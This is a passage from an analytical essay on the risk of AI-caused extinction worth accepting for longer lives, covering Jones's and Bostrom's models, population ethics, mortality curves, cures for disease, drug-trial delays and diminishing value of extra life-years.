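It is hard to say which assumption about births is most realistic. Birth rates have usually fallen some time after death rates, which suggests that 29% is too high for a planner who counts everyone. But nobody knows how many children people would have if they expected to live for 200 years. They might have more over a lifetime even if they had fewer per decade.

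### Extending lives or replacing them

When population growth is fixed, Jones's planner sees no difference between one person who lives for 200 years and two people who live for 100 years each, one after the other. Arrhenius (2008), in *Life Extension versus Replacement*, examines this view by comparing two worlds in which every year of life is equally good. In one, five billion people live for 100 years, and then another five billion do the same. In the other, the original five billion live for 200 years. A planner who only adds up well-being is indifferent, but Arrhenius thinks many people would prefer to extend the existing lives. He considers two theories that support this preference and rejects both.

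Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a fixed amount from the well-being in every life, so a new life improves the world only if it contains more than that amount. If the critical level is 40 good years, two lives of 100 years count for 60 each, or 120 together, while one life of 200 years counts for 160. A planner who applied this view to people not yet born, without discounting, would accept an extinction risk of up to 25% to double their lifespans, even if the population did not grow.

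However, a critical level of 40 years doesn't always favour the longer life. Arrhenius imagines parents whose child will live for 80 good years if they have no more children. If they have another baby, the baby will live for 80 good years, but the first child for only 41. Without the baby, the total is 80 − 40 = 40. With the baby, it is (80 − 40) + (41 − 40) = 41, so under the theory they should have the baby and let the first child die early. Avoiding this requires a higher critical level, which creates a worse problem. Adding many good lives that fall below the level can then count as worse than adding a smaller number of lives full of suffering. Arrhenius calls this the Very Sadistic Conclusion and considers it a decisive reason to reject the theory.

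The other theory, comparativism, says that an outcome is worse if it leaves people worse off than they could have been. Somebody who dies at 100 but could have lived to 200 has a complaint, but somebody who was never born does not. This fits the common feeling about existing people much better. In Jones's model, a planner who accepts comparativism falls somewhere between counting everyone equally and counting only people alive today, depending on how much weight the planner gives these complaints.

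Arrhenius shows that no finite weight on existing people's complaints protects them in every case. Ten people might each have a long life worth 10 units, for a total of 100. In the alternative, the same ten have short lives worth 1 unit each, and another 200 people also have lives worth 1 unit. If each lost unit counts as one unit of complaint, the alternative scores 210 − 90 = 120, which is more than 100. Giving complaints absolute priority solves this problem, but then sparing one existing person a pinprick can justify giving a vast number of future people lives barely worth living.

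Comparativism also makes it easy to favour the present at the expense of later generations. Arrhenius describes an energy policy that lengthens the lives of people alive now, while its waste shortens the lives of people born later. Those later people would never have existed under a different policy, so under comparativism they have no complaint. Comparativism therefore supports the policy even though it adds nothing to total well-being. It could also support an AI that lengthened lives today but left a more dangerous world behind.

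The preference for extending lives is hard to turn into a consistent theory, as these objections show, but it may still be right and remains a reasonable ground for rejecting the 4.9%. A planner who thinks it matters whether existing people go on living has to give them some extra weight, but Arrhenius's examples leave it unclear how much.

### Bostrom's calculation for people now alive

Bostrom counts only existing people, an approach that philosophers call person-affecting. Without superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), he gives them 40 more years on average, because world life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at about 0.07% a year, the rate for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If society must choose between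 launching superintelligence now and never launching it, a launch raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − δ) × 1,400 > 40,

which means any δ below 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

The calculation compares years only with years, so it doesn't depend on γ or the value of a statistical life. It also leaves out discounting, and including it changes the result a lot. At a discount rate of 3%, which Bostrom uses in some of his later models, the 40 expected years are worth about 18 discounted years and the 1,400 about 33. The limit falls from 97% to 44%, and it would rise only to 45% even if people could live forever. Some readers objected that the figure of 1,400 was arbitrary, and Bostrom agreed that he had picked it somewhat arbitrarily, as an illustration. The exact figure hardly matters at a 3% discount rate, though without discounting a longer life would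 push the limit closer to 100%.

The tolerable risk also varies widely around the average for everybody alive. If AI added 20 years to every life, someone with 10 years left could accept a risk of up to 67%, while someone with 60 years left could accept only 25%. One reader objected that the rich might keep the new medicine for themselves. If only a tenth of people got it, average life expectancy would still rise from 40 years to 176. The highest tolerable risk based on that average would be 77%, although any risk would be a loss for the other nine tenths.

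Other critics object that existing people care about more than their own remaining years. Haggstrom cares about future generations, and suspects that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000, though he cites no survey. In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, one critic imagines everyone becoming infertile but living happily until they die. Under Bostrom's calculation this would be no loss, but almost any politician would call it a catastrophe.

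Bostrom replies that he would not defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that working out what each part implies is worthwhile. He adds that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live centuries from now. That is true of budgets, but governments can spend little on people in the distant future and still care whether humanity survives.

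Even modest concern for later generations can change the decision when waiting is possible. One reader modified Bostrom's timing model so that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% initial risk that falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch moved from 8 months to 11 years away.

Another reader took the calculation to mean that a 97% risk of extinction would be acceptable. Bostrom replied that saying so would be "highly misleading". In his view, the calculation shows only that a launch raises life expectancy at any risk below that level, and leaves out other things that matter, such as who benefits and whether added years lose value in a very long life. He is right about what the arithmetic proves, but the table of limits in his paper is headed "Acceptable AI-risk", so the reader's interpretation was understandable.

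### Whether extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths

The same reader also asked whether people would accept a bargain in which 97% of humanity is certain to die and the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Bostrom had said in a footnote that his probability of doom could also be read as the expected fraction of people who die, so this bargain and a 97% risk of extinction are equally good in his calculation. The reader found the bargain horrible but thought the risk of extinction was worse, because the survivors of the bargain could have children and rebuild.

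Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting a technology develop, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. He added that the lottery leaves a few people with enormously long lives and everyone else dead, which some people would count against it. A shared risk avoids that inequality, which counts in its favour, but it is hard to believe that this outweighs the loss of every future generation.

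Jones's planner also treats a chance of extinction and the same expected number of separate deaths as equally bad. Jones accepts that people who see the two differently could arrive at lower cutoffs, but doesn't work out how much lower.

The formula makes this easy to calculate. Let G be the welfare gained if AI succeeds, U₀ the welfare without AI, and k the number of times worse extinction is than the loss of U₀ alone. The planner is indifferent when (1 − δ)·G = δ·k·U₀, so

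δ*/(1 − δ*) = G/(k·U₀).

The left side is the odds of extinction, so making extinction twice as bad halves the highest acceptable odds. In Jones's central case, this lowers the highest acceptable risk from 29% (odds of about 0.41 to 1) to 17% (about 0.2 to 1).

| How bad extinction is, compared with the original calculation | Jones, 10% growth | Jones, 10% growth and halved mortality | Bostrom, 40 years against 1,400 |
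|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 4.9% | 29% | 97% |
| Twice as bad | 2.5% | 17% | 94% |
| 10 times as bad | 0.5% | 3.9% | 77% |
| 100 times as bad | 0.05% | 0.4% | 25% |

How large k should be depends partly on whom the planner already counts. Jones's planner includes future generations in U₀, so their lost well-being can't justify a higher k unless the discount rate gives them too little weight. Otherwise, a higher k would need another reason, such as the end of every culture, or of projects like science that people carry on across generations. The case for raising k is stronger in Bostrom's calculation, which gives future people no weight. But if people valued humanity's survival as much as their own remaining years, k would be 2, and the limit would still be 94%. To bring the limit down to 1%, extinction would have to be about 3,400 times as bad as the loss of everyone's remaining 40 years.

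Evidence about what people think is limited. One participant in the discussion of Bostrom's paper cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, who found that people do not see extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. That gives some support to Jones's symmetric treatment. But people's first answers to an unfamiliar question are weak evidence of what they would think after considering it carefully, and a planner might reasonably want to know that before risking everyone's life.

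Longer lives justify more risk than faster growth does, even if extinction is treated as especially bad. In Jones's central case, a planner who expects AI to halve mortality as well as speed up growth can accept odds of extinction about eight times as high as one who expects only faster growth, and this ratio stays the same however bad extinction is assumed to be. But if extinction is ten times as bad as the model assumes, even the planner who expects both benefits should refuse a 4% risk.

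## How many years lower death rates would add

Jones's cutoffs of 25% to 30% are based on life expectancy doubling, which depends on his assumption that the yearly risk of death is 1% at every age. Real death rates rise steeply with age, and halving them at every age would add only about eight years to life expectancy.

### Why halving death rates adds eight years

Kirkwood (2015), in *Deciphering death*, recounts how the actuary Benjamin Gompertz showed in 1825 that death rates rise exponentially over much of adult life. In Gompertz's formula, the yearly death rate at age a is

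m(a) = α·e^(βa),

where α sets the overall level of mortality and β how fast it rises with age. *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* fits the formula to American men between 2010 and 2019, with an α of 0.000058 and a β of 0.085. A man's yearly risk of death is then about 0.17% at 40, 2.2% at 70 and 12% at 90. It doubles every log 2/β years, or about every eight years.

Now suppose AI halves the death rate at every age. Since eight years of ageing double the risk, half of today's risk at age a is the same as today's full risk at age a − 8:

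½·α·e^(βa) ≈ α·e^(β(a−8)).

A 70-year-old would have the same risk of dying as a 62-year-old has today. The risk would still rise with age, but people would reach each level eight years later. Few people in rich countries die young, so life expectancy at birth there would also rise by about eight years. In Jones's model, by contrast, the risk of dying is the same at every age.

A second halving would add another eight years or so. To raise life expectancy from 80 to 160, AI would have to halve death rates ten times, to about a thousandth of their present level.

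Demographers measure this difference with life table entropy, the percentage by which life expectancy rises when all death rates fall by 1%. According to *Cross-sectional Average Length of Life Entropy (ℋCAL)*, it equals 1 when death rates are the same at all ages and 0 when everyone dies at the same age. The fitted formula for American men gives about 0.15, so Jones's assumption makes small cuts in mortality look almost seven times as effective as they are.

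Gompertz's formula fits less well at very young and very old ages. After about 80, death rates rise more slowly than it predicts, though *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors* attributes part of the apparent slowdown to inaccurate records. If the slowdown is real, halving death rates adds somewhat more years than the formula implies, but still far fewer than 100.

### The risk worth accepting for eight years

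If AI would raise someone's remaining years from 40 to 48 without changing her consumption, and she doesn't discount the future, she is indifferent when the risk of catastrophe, δ, satisfies (1 − δ) × 48 = 40. The cutoff is then about 17%. At a discount rate of 1%, 40 years are worth 33.0 discounted years and 48 are worth 38.1, so the cutoff is between 13% and 14%. At 3% it is about 8%.

This approximation treats the length of her life as certain. Under the fitted death rates, a 40-year-old man also has about 40 years left on average, but he may die much earlier or later. Halving those rates adds 7.7 years to that average, and the cutoffs barely change.

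| Discount rate | Exactly 40 years left, gains 8 | Age 40, fitted death rates halved | Jones's constant death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.7% | 16.2% | 50% |
| 1% | 13.5% | 13.3% | 25% |
| 3% | 8.4% | 8.8% | 12.5% |

People not yet born would accept less risk, because eight years add proportionally less to a whole life than to the remainder of one. At a 1% discount rate, lengthening a life from 80 to 88 years justifies a risk of about 6%. Jones gets 25% when he adds up the lifetimes of successive generations, so realistic death rates reduce the tolerable risk by about three quarters.

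Even so, if γ is 2, eight more years of life are worth more than much faster growth. At a 1% discount rate, the person with 40 years left would accept a risk of about 6.5% for growth of 10% a year instead of 2%, and 19.5% if she also gained the eight years. Longer life still triples the risk worth accepting, compared with a sixfold increase in Jones's version.

### What curing cancer or heart disease would add

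Jones models a halving of mortality because an AI powerful enough to produce 10% growth might also cure cancer and heart disease. In slides from July 2025, Jones drops the "might" and treats the cures as following from the growth. Demographers have estimated how much such cures would raise life expectancy by removing one cause of death from the statistics and recalculating.

A newborn American's chance of dying of heart disease was 31%, and of cancer 22%, according to *United States life tables eliminating certain causes of death, 1999-2001*, a set of official tables from the National Center for Health Statistics. Demo Memo's *What If We Eliminated Cancer?* (2013) reports that life expectancy would rise by 3.7 years without heart disease and by 3.2 years without cancer. These are averages over everybody, including people who would have died of something else. Those who would have died of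 cancer would gain 14.6 years, and those who would have died of heart disease would gain 11.8. The gain is smaller for heart disease because it tends to kill later.

The gains are small because the people saved are still old. *A Comparative Analysis of Aging Across Causes of Death* finds that in 2020 the death rates from cardiovascular disease and from cancer each rose by about 10% with every year of age. A man who survives a heart attack at 80 therefore faces a high risk of cancer, and by 88 that risk has roughly doubled. Demographers call such causes of death competing risks. *The Rationale for Delaying Aging and the Prevention of Age-Related Diseases* puts the gain from eliminating all cardiovascular disease even lower, at 2.87 years, because many of those saved would die of diabetes, cancer or Alzheimer's disease within a couple of years.

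The benefit also depends on how common the disease is. In China in 2019, eliminating cardiovascular deaths would have added 8.1 years to life expectancy and eliminating cancer would have added 2.7, according to *Association of Major Chronic Noncommunicable Diseases and Life Expectancy in China, 2019*.

Curing two diseases together adds more years of life than the sum of the gains from curing each alone, because fewer other causes of death remain. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 53% of American deaths in the official tables, so curing both would roughly halve the death rate, which is the reduction Jones assumes. If the two diseases caused the same share of deaths at every age, Gompertz's formula would give a gain of about nine years.

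In *Reframing the epidemiological transition as increasing returns to tackling aging-related diseases*, Ashwin, Bloom and colleagues (2026) go much further and consider removing every disease whose burden keeps rising with age, including heart disease, type 2 diabetes, dementia and several cancers. They estimate that this would raise world life expectancy by 17.4 years, to just over 90. They conclude that average lives would still not be extremely long, because old people would remain vulnerable to infections and other causes of death.

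A newborn who doesn't discount the future could accept a risk of about 19% in exchange for 17.4 extra years of life. A 70-year-old could accept a risk of 56%, because eliminating these diseases would raise remaining life expectancy at that age by 125%, a much larger proportional gain than the newborn's.

### Slowing ageing itself

A treatment that slowed ageing would reduce β, the rate at which the risk of death rises with age, and would therefore act on many diseases at once. *The economic value of targeting aging* (Scott, Ellison and Sinclair, 2021) models this by making biological age rise more slowly than calendar age. In the formula fitted to American men, halving β throughout life would raise life expectancy from 79 years to about 142, a gain of 63 years, compared with eight from halving α.

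People already alive would gain fewer years, because some of their ageing has already happened. The table applies the fitted formula to men of 40 and 70 and gives the risk each could accept for the extra years, without discounting.

| What happens today | Years left at 40 (now 40) | Risk cutoff | Years left at 70 (now 15) | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death rates halve | 48 | 16% | 21 | 27% |
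| Ageing continues at half speed | 65 | 39% | 21 | 27% |
| The body becomes 20 years younger, then ages normally | 59 | 32% | 31 | 50% |
| Ageing stops | 575 | 93% | 45 | 66% |

Slower ageing would help the 70-year-old no more than lower death rates would, while repairing existing damage would help him much more. The 40-year-old gains centuries of extra life only if ageing stops altogether, and the value of those centuries depends heavily on the discount rate. At a 3% rate, the highest risk of catastrophe he would accept in exchange for stopping ageing falls from 93% to 29%.

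Slower ageing would also keep people healthier. Scott and colleagues calculate that a 40-year-old would pay about $199,000 for one more year of life expectancy if health declined as it does now, and $334,000 if the year came from slower ageing. A cutoff based only on years of life is therefore too low for a treatment that slows ageing and too high for one that mainly prolongs frailty.

The same study considers metformin, a common diabetes drug that may protect against several diseases of old age. If its apparent effects are real, taking it from age 75 would raise life expectancy at birth by 2.9 years, nearly as much as a cure for cancer. But the estimates come from a study of older men with diabetes, and Scott and colleagues say a large trial has yet to confirm them.

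### Whether AI could lengthen life this much

Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in 2024 that AI could double human lifespans. The fitted formula implies that even halving the speed of ageing from birth would not quite double them. Bostrom expects superintelligence to deliver rejuvenation therapies that restore old people to "full youthful vigor", and assumes a life expectancy of 1,400 years. He calls this conservative because AI could also prevent accidents, infections and suicides.

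Bostrom's assumption requires far more than curing diseases one by one. An 80-year-old American man has about a 5% chance of dying within a year, and this would have to fall by a factor of about 75 to reach the 0.07% that Bostrom uses. Bostrom also considers a gain of only 20 years, in case medicine does not affect ageing itself. This pessimistic case is still rather generous, because 20 years is more than Ashwin and colleagues estimate would be gained by eliminating every ageing-related disease.

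S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues argued in 2024 that radical life extension is implausible this century. They define "radical" as a rise in life expectancy of about 0.3 years per year, which would add eight years in under three decades. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article on the longevity site lifespan.io, reports that they studied the eight countries with the highest life expectancy, plus Hong Kong and the United States, and found that progress had slowed markedly since 1990. At current death rates, 5.1% of women and 1.8% of men would reach 100.

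They also calculated that raising men's life expectancy from 82 to 83 would require a 9.5% cut in all death rates, which is close to what Gompertz's formula implies. For women, raising it from 88 to 89 would require a 20.3% cut. If each further year required the same proportional cut, halving death rates would add about seven years for men but only three for women. An estimate of eight years may therefore be too high for the populations that already live longest.

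Several researchers who replied accepted the data but rejected the forecast. Steven Austad, a biologist who has a bet with Olshansky that someone alive in 2000 will live to 150, called the study compelling about the recent past. Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research against ageing, agreed that gains of more than a decade would need fundamental breakthroughs, but said the paper gave no grounds for calling them implausible. William Mair, a Harvard biologist, noted in the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024) that the study looks back at 1990 to 2019. Olshansky and colleagues say that the limits they describe "are not brick walls".

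Both sides agree that treating one disease after another will probably add a decade or so of life, and that a much larger gain would require medicine to change ageing. Evidence from past decades can't settle whether AI will find a way to do that, because no treatment in those decades slowed human ageing.

*Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004) argues that a modest success in extending life could lead to much larger gains. It rejects the view that medicine could extend life by perhaps 30% and then stop, because early successes tend to speed up research. People who gained 20 years from a first treatment might also live to receive a better one. This is a reason to give some weight to very long lives, but it assumes that the first treatment works.

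### The wait for new medicines

AI has so far made more difference to finding drugs than to proving that they work. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) reports that 75 drugs or vaccines from AI-focused companies had entered human trials. As of October 2026, American regulators had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). AI-found drugs pass early safety trials 80% to 90% of the time, but only about 40% pass Phase 2, where doctors first look for signs that a drug helps patients. Other drugs pass Phase 2 at about the same rate.

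The most advanced example is rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and usually kills within two to four years of diagnosis. On 9 September, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that it had given the drug to the first patient in what it calls the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. Phase 3 is the large final test before approval. PharmaVoice reports that the trial is in China and lasts 52 weeks.

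Even a complete cure would barely raise average life expectancy, because relatively few people die of this disease. Insilico Medicine has also announced that rentosertib lowered patients' biological age on six "ageing clocks", which estimate the body's age from biological measurements. This is weak evidence that the drug lengthens life, because the trial was small, the patients were sick, and nobody yet knows whether a lower reading means a later death.

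Santoro (2026) argues that finding molecules was never the expensive, failure-prone part of making a medicine, and that AI has done little to improve trials. Better AI might pick drugs that fail less often, or predict results well enough for regulators to accept shorter trials. But confirming that a treatment lengthens healthy people's lives would probably still require following them for years.

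These delays lower the risk worth accepting, because some people die before the treatment arrives and the survivors are older when it does. The table shows the effect of halving the fitted death rates after a delay, again without discounting.

| Delay | Average gain at 40 | Risk cutoff | Average gain at 70 | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 years | 16% | 5.8 years | 27% |
| 10 years | 7.1 years | 15% | 3.2 years | 17% |
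| 20 years | 6.1 years | 13% | 1.0 years | 6% |

A 40-year-old loses little if lower death rates arrive 20 years late, because he is unlikely to die in that time. A 70-year-old has only a 31% chance of living another 20 years, so the same delay removes most of his reason to accept a risk of catastrophe.

Bostrom expects that AI systems just short of full human ability would not reduce mortality quickly, because new treatments must go through trials and then reach patients around the world. Yet in his models, mortality drops as soon as superintelligence arrives. If it dropped 20 years later, his limit of 97% would fall only to 95%, since the survivors could expect 1,400 more years. At a 3% discount rate, however, the same delay would cut the limit from 44% to 21%.

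## Whether extra years also lose value as lives lengthen

Apart from discounting, Jones's planner values every year of a long life equally, as Hall and Jones do. Many people may not value the years of their own lives this way.

### A coin toss between 80 years and none

Suppose a woman expects to live exactly 40 more years, and someone offers her a coin toss. She lives 80 more years in the same health and comfort if it lands heads, and dies immediately if it lands tails. She gets 40 years on average whether she accepts or refuses, so the standard model implies that she shouldn't care which she does if she doesn't discount the future. Bostrom thinks few people would accept such a toss, and that many would still refuse if heads also brought $10,000 or one more year of life.

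The economist Antoine Bommier (2006), in *Uncertain Lifetime and Intertemporal Choice*, shows that the usual way of modelling uncertain survival implies that people are neutral towards risks to the length of their lives, and calls this a strong assumption. *Evidence on individual preferences for longevity risk* (2015) tested it with a survey of the American population and found roughly 75% of respondents were not neutral. That figure covers both people who would refuse the toss and any who enjoy such gambles.

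Discounting gives the woman a reason to prefer 40 certain years to an even chance of 80. At a rate of 1%, 40 years are worth 33 discounted years and 80 are worth 55, so an even chance of 80 is worth only 27.5. But Bommier argues that a dislike of gambling with one's lifespan can look like impatience, though the two attitudes are different. If the woman might die in 40 years or in 80, she will be alive for a holiday 60 years from now only if she has the long life. If well-being counts for less in a life that already holds a lot of it, she will prefer a holiday now, and an economist who studies her saving may conclude that she is impatient.

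The two are hard to distinguish by looking at how people save. Bommier (2007) compares the standard model with one in which people have no time preference but dislike risks to their lifetime well-being. The second model can reproduce every prediction of the first as long as death rates stay the same, but its predictions differ radically when death rates change. That is a problem for Jones's calculation, which takes its discounting from ordinary economic behaviour and then halves the death rate. Bommier and Villeneuve (2004), in *Risk Aversion and the Value of Risk to Life*, argue that a model with this kind of risk aversion also fits the available data on the value of life better.

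### How lifespan curvature changes the cutoffs

A simple way to let added years lose value is to write lifetime utility as

x^(1−σ)·u(c),

where x is the number of years a person has left and σ is the lifespan curvature. If σ is 0, every year counts the same. If σ is 0.26, the 80th year is worth about 84% as much as the 40th, and the 1,400th is worth about 40% as much.

If AI multiplies the remaining years by k and leaves consumption unchanged, the person is indifferent when (1 − δ)·(kx)^(1−σ) = x^(1−σ). Both x and u(c) cancel out, which leaves

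δ* = 1 − k^(−(1−σ)).

The same formula works when the length of life is uncertain and the death rate is constant, because halving the death rate doubles every possible lifetime. The table shows the results for someone with 40 years left, without discounting.

| Lifespan curvature (σ) | 40 years become 48 | 40 years become 80 | 40 years become 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 50% | 97% |
| 0.26 | 13% | 40% | 93% |
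| 0.35 | 11% | 36% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 29% | 83% |
| 0.585 | 7% | 25% | 77% |

For a doubling of life, a σ of 0.26 has almost exactly the same effect as a 1% discount rate, and both give a cutoff of 40%. The effects differ for very long lives because discounting limits the value of a long life, while this kind of curvature doesn't as long as σ is below 1. For example, 1,400 years would justify a risk of 67% with a 1% discount rate and 93% with a σ of 0.26.

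Using both lowers the cutoff further. In Jones's model with a high γ, halving mortality lengthens a person's life from 50 to 67 discounted years, which justifies a 25% risk. If lifetime utility is proportional to the number of discounted years raised to the power 0.74 (σ = 0.26), the cutoff falls to 19%, and at σ = 0.5 it falls to 13%. Even 13% is well above the 4.9% that Jones's planner would accept for 10% growth alone at γ = 2.

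The formula fails if σ is 1 or more. At exactly 1, longer life adds nothing, and above 1, x^(1−σ) falls as life gets longer. The solution, which economists also use for consumption, is to include a constant that acts as a ceiling. If σ is 2 and the person's present 40 years count as 1 unit, the value of x units can be K − 1/x, which rises with x but stays below K.

Suppose K is 7, the same as the utility ceiling for consumption at γ = 2. Doubling the person's remaining years would then justify a risk of about 8%, and an endless life only 14%. An endless life with infinite consumption would justify 27%. No evidence supports this K, and the formula absurdly makes having less than six years left worse than being dead. But the example shows how much Jones's result depends on putting a ceiling on the value of consumption and none on the value of extra years.

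The cutoff also depends on whether x counts all the years of a person's life or only those she has left. A 40-year-old who expects to reach 80 might judge her life as a whole. A catastrophe would then leave her with 40 years rather than zero, and doubling her remaining years would raise her total from 80 to 120. Her cutoff would be 47% instead of 40% at a σ of 0.26, and 43% instead of 29% at a σ of 0.5. Curvature has a smaller effect when x counts her whole life because a catastrophe can't take away the years she has already lived.

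An example from Bostrom helps separate these views. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a disease that will kill them at 30, and a single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. If the value of extra years depends on the length of the whole life, the two have equal claims. If it depends only on how many years remain, and falls as they add up, the 20-year-old has the stronger claim because he has fewer left. Bostrom finds the first answer more plausible but doesn't rule out the second.

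### Why health spending can keep rising anyway

Hall and Jones pointed out that their main result on health spending holds even with strong curvature of this kind. Living 1% longer adds about α% to lifetime utility, where α = 1 − σ, however long people already live. Curvature therefore only multiplies the right side of their rule for the health share by α.

A low α reduces the best health share at every income, but the share still rises as people get richer and v(c) grows. In the earlier example, doubling a society's consumption raised its best health share from 15% to 28%. If α is 0.1 and everything else stays the same, the share is far smaller but still more than doubles, from 1.7% to 3.7%. Hall and Jones wanted to explain why the share rises.

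The same defence doesn't work for the risk cutoff, which depends on α itself. With an α of 0.1, the highest risk worth accepting for a doubling of life falls from 50% to 7%. Someone deciding whether to risk extinction has to weigh all the years they have left, including the most valuable ones, against additional years at the end of a long life, whereas a decision to spend a little more on health involves only a few extra months and a little consumption.

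Even the result about health spending requires α to stay constant. If there were a ceiling on the value of a long life, 1% more life would add less and less value as people approached that ceiling, and the health share could stop rising.

### What surveys find

Most estimates of σ come from health economics, where researchers measure the benefits of treatment in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1 and a year in poor health counts as less. Researchers often estimate the lower value with a time trade-off, for example by asking how many healthy years would be as good as ten years with constant back pain. If the answer is six, and every year counts the same, a year with back pain is worth 0.6. If later years count for less, the last four of ten healthy years hold less than 40% of the total value, so a year with back pain is worth more than 0.6.

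Abellán-Perpiñán, Pinto-Prades and colleagues (2006), in *Towards a better QALY model*, used two surveys to test whether every year counts the same. The working-paper version, *A Test of the Predictive Validity of Non-linear QALY Models*, describes the surveys. In the first, 977 people in Spain answered time trade-off questions about health problems that would last ten years. In the second, 300 people compared two ways of spending the next year, each followed by nine healthy years and then death. One option was a whole year with a particular health problem, and the other was part of a year in full health and the rest in the worst health state on the survey's list. Interviewers adjusted the split between full health and the worst state until people had no preference between the two options.

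If every year counted the same, the answers to the first survey should have predicted the splits in the second, but the predictions were significantly wrong for 34 of the 41 health problems. The predictions fitted best when the value of a life rose with its length to the power 0.65 (σ = 0.35). With that power, they were not significantly wrong for 32 of the 41. Earlier studies had found average powers between 0.74 and 1.03, so some found no loss of value.

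A much larger online survey, reported in *Quality-Adjusted Life-Years without Constant Proportionality*, found stronger curvature. Its 5,367 respondents each made 30 to 40 choices between a longer life with health problems and a shorter one without. The best fit was a power of 0.415, or a σ of 0.585. At that value, doubling life justifies a risk of 25% instead of 50%.

These surveys are a weak guide to the risks people would accept for much longer lives. Nobody in the Spanish surveys had to imagine gambling with their life, so the results don't show how people feel about a risk of dying early. Abellán Perpiñán and colleagues also point out that their estimate mixes impatience with the falling value of extra years as life gets longer, and that the two are hard to separate. Their questions covered ten years at most, and the options in the second survey differed only in the first year. Using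 the same power for 1,400 years assumes that the pattern they found still holds over that much longer span.

Even over shorter periods, the pattern may not be stable. A power function implies that someone who would give up four years out of ten to spend the rest in good health would give up 16 out of 40. *On the (not so) constant proportional trade-off in TTO* (Attema and Brouwer, 2010) describes the evidence for this as mixed.

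### Bostrom's calculation with curvature

Bostrom takes a σ of 0.26 from this literature and also tries 0.15 and 0.35. He uses a 3% discount rate and assumes that AI would make each year of life twice as good. On these assumptions, people today have the equivalent of about 18 discounted years left, and a successful launch would give them 65. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, the highest justifiable risk of catastrophe would be 72% with a σ of 0, 61% with 0.26, and 56% with 0.35.

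In Bostrom's models where society can delay the launch, curvature makes the best waiting times longer and the risk at launch somewhat lower, but he concludes that even substantial risk aversion doesn't radically change his findings. He gets broadly similar results with an exponential function, which caps the value of a long life, although this function can imply much more caution when the possible gain is very large.

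His calculation probably counts impatience twice. The surveys measured how people value ordinary years, so the answers already reflect any discounting, but he applies the resulting curvature to years he has already discounted. This makes his results too cautious. A σ taken from the Spanish surveys may also be too low, because they left out any fear of gambling with one's life. That error works in the opposite direction, and we don't know which of the two is larger.

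The coin toss doesn't settle the matter either, because somebody who refuses it even with an extra year of life as a bonus could have any σ above about 0.02. It would be better to ask how large a risk of immediate death people would accept to double their remaining years. Someone who would accept at most 10%, and doesn't discount the future, has a σ of about 0.85. For that person, even 1,400 years would justify a risk of only 42%. Many people might answer this way, and if they did, Bostrom's range for σ would be much too low.

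### Whether a life can be complete

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *The Makropulos Case* (1973) that an endless life would eventually become unbearable. The title refers to Elina Makropulos, a character in a Karel Čapek play who takes an elixir and stays 42 years old for three centuries. She becomes bored and cold, refuses another dose and dies.

Williams thinks certain desires give people a reason to go on living. Someone may want food only if they will be alive to need it, but wanting to finish a book or raise a child is a reason to stay alive. He argues that a person whose character stays the same would eventually run out of such desires. If their character changes enough to produce new ones, it is unclear whether the earlier person has a reason to look forward to that life.

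The philosopher John Martin Fischer replies that people can enjoy many pleasures, such as good meals, music and friendship, again and again, as long as they don't have too much of them at once. Another reply is that people change a great deal even in a normal life. A ten-year-old has good reason to want to grow up, although she will care about very different things at 70. Elina is also a special case because everyone she knew as a young woman has died, whereas a general treatment for ageing would keep people's friends and families alive too.

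Williams's argument is about living forever, and even if he is right, it doesn't imply that the next 40 years would be worth less than the last 40. Suppose people would enjoy 300 more years and get nothing from any after that, but could choose to die at that point. At the death rate Bostrom assumes, they could expect about 270 good years. Without discounting, the prospect of 270 years instead of 40 would still justify a risk of catastrophe of up to 85%.

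The view that Bostrom calls "full cup" has a much larger effect. It holds that dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living much longer adds little because life is already full by then. By the formula fitted to American death rates, a 40-year-old man can expect to live about 28 of the 30 years before he turns 70. Medicine could give him at most two more years that count, so he should accept a risk of no more than about 7%, unless AI also made his life better. A 70-year-old would have almost nothing to gain or lose.

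Bostrom rejects the view that extra years lose value as lives lengthen. He thinks it seems plausible mainly because old age now tends to bring illness, loneliness and the loss of independence, and a treatment that restored youth would remove much of this. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, who said how much of a year of life they would give up to spend the rest in excellent health. More than two thirds would give up a month at most. The people who made decisions for these patients underestimated their reluctance, and patients who survived another year were then willing to give up even less.

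The hospital study is strong evidence against the idea that life stops being valuable at 70. If people in poor health at 80 want nearly every month they can get, healthy people that age would presumably want at least as much. But the study doesn't show whether anyone would feel the same at 300.

### How one medical advance can make the next more valuable

Murphy and Topel (2006), in *The Value of Health and Longevity*, find that gains in longevity increase each other's value. A cure for cancer, for example, is worth more once medicine can prevent heart attacks, because more people live long enough to benefit from it. They estimate that the fall in American death rates since 1970 has made further progress in health about 18% more valuable.

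This is compatible with extra years losing value as lives lengthen. In Murphy and Topel's example, the second cure is worth more because it saves more years, even if each of those years is worth less than the one before. Suppose the death rate is 1% at every age, and medicine cuts it by a quarter of a percentage point twice. The first cut adds 33 years to life expectancy and the second adds 67. At a σ of 0.26, the second cut is still worth about 1.8 times as much as the first.

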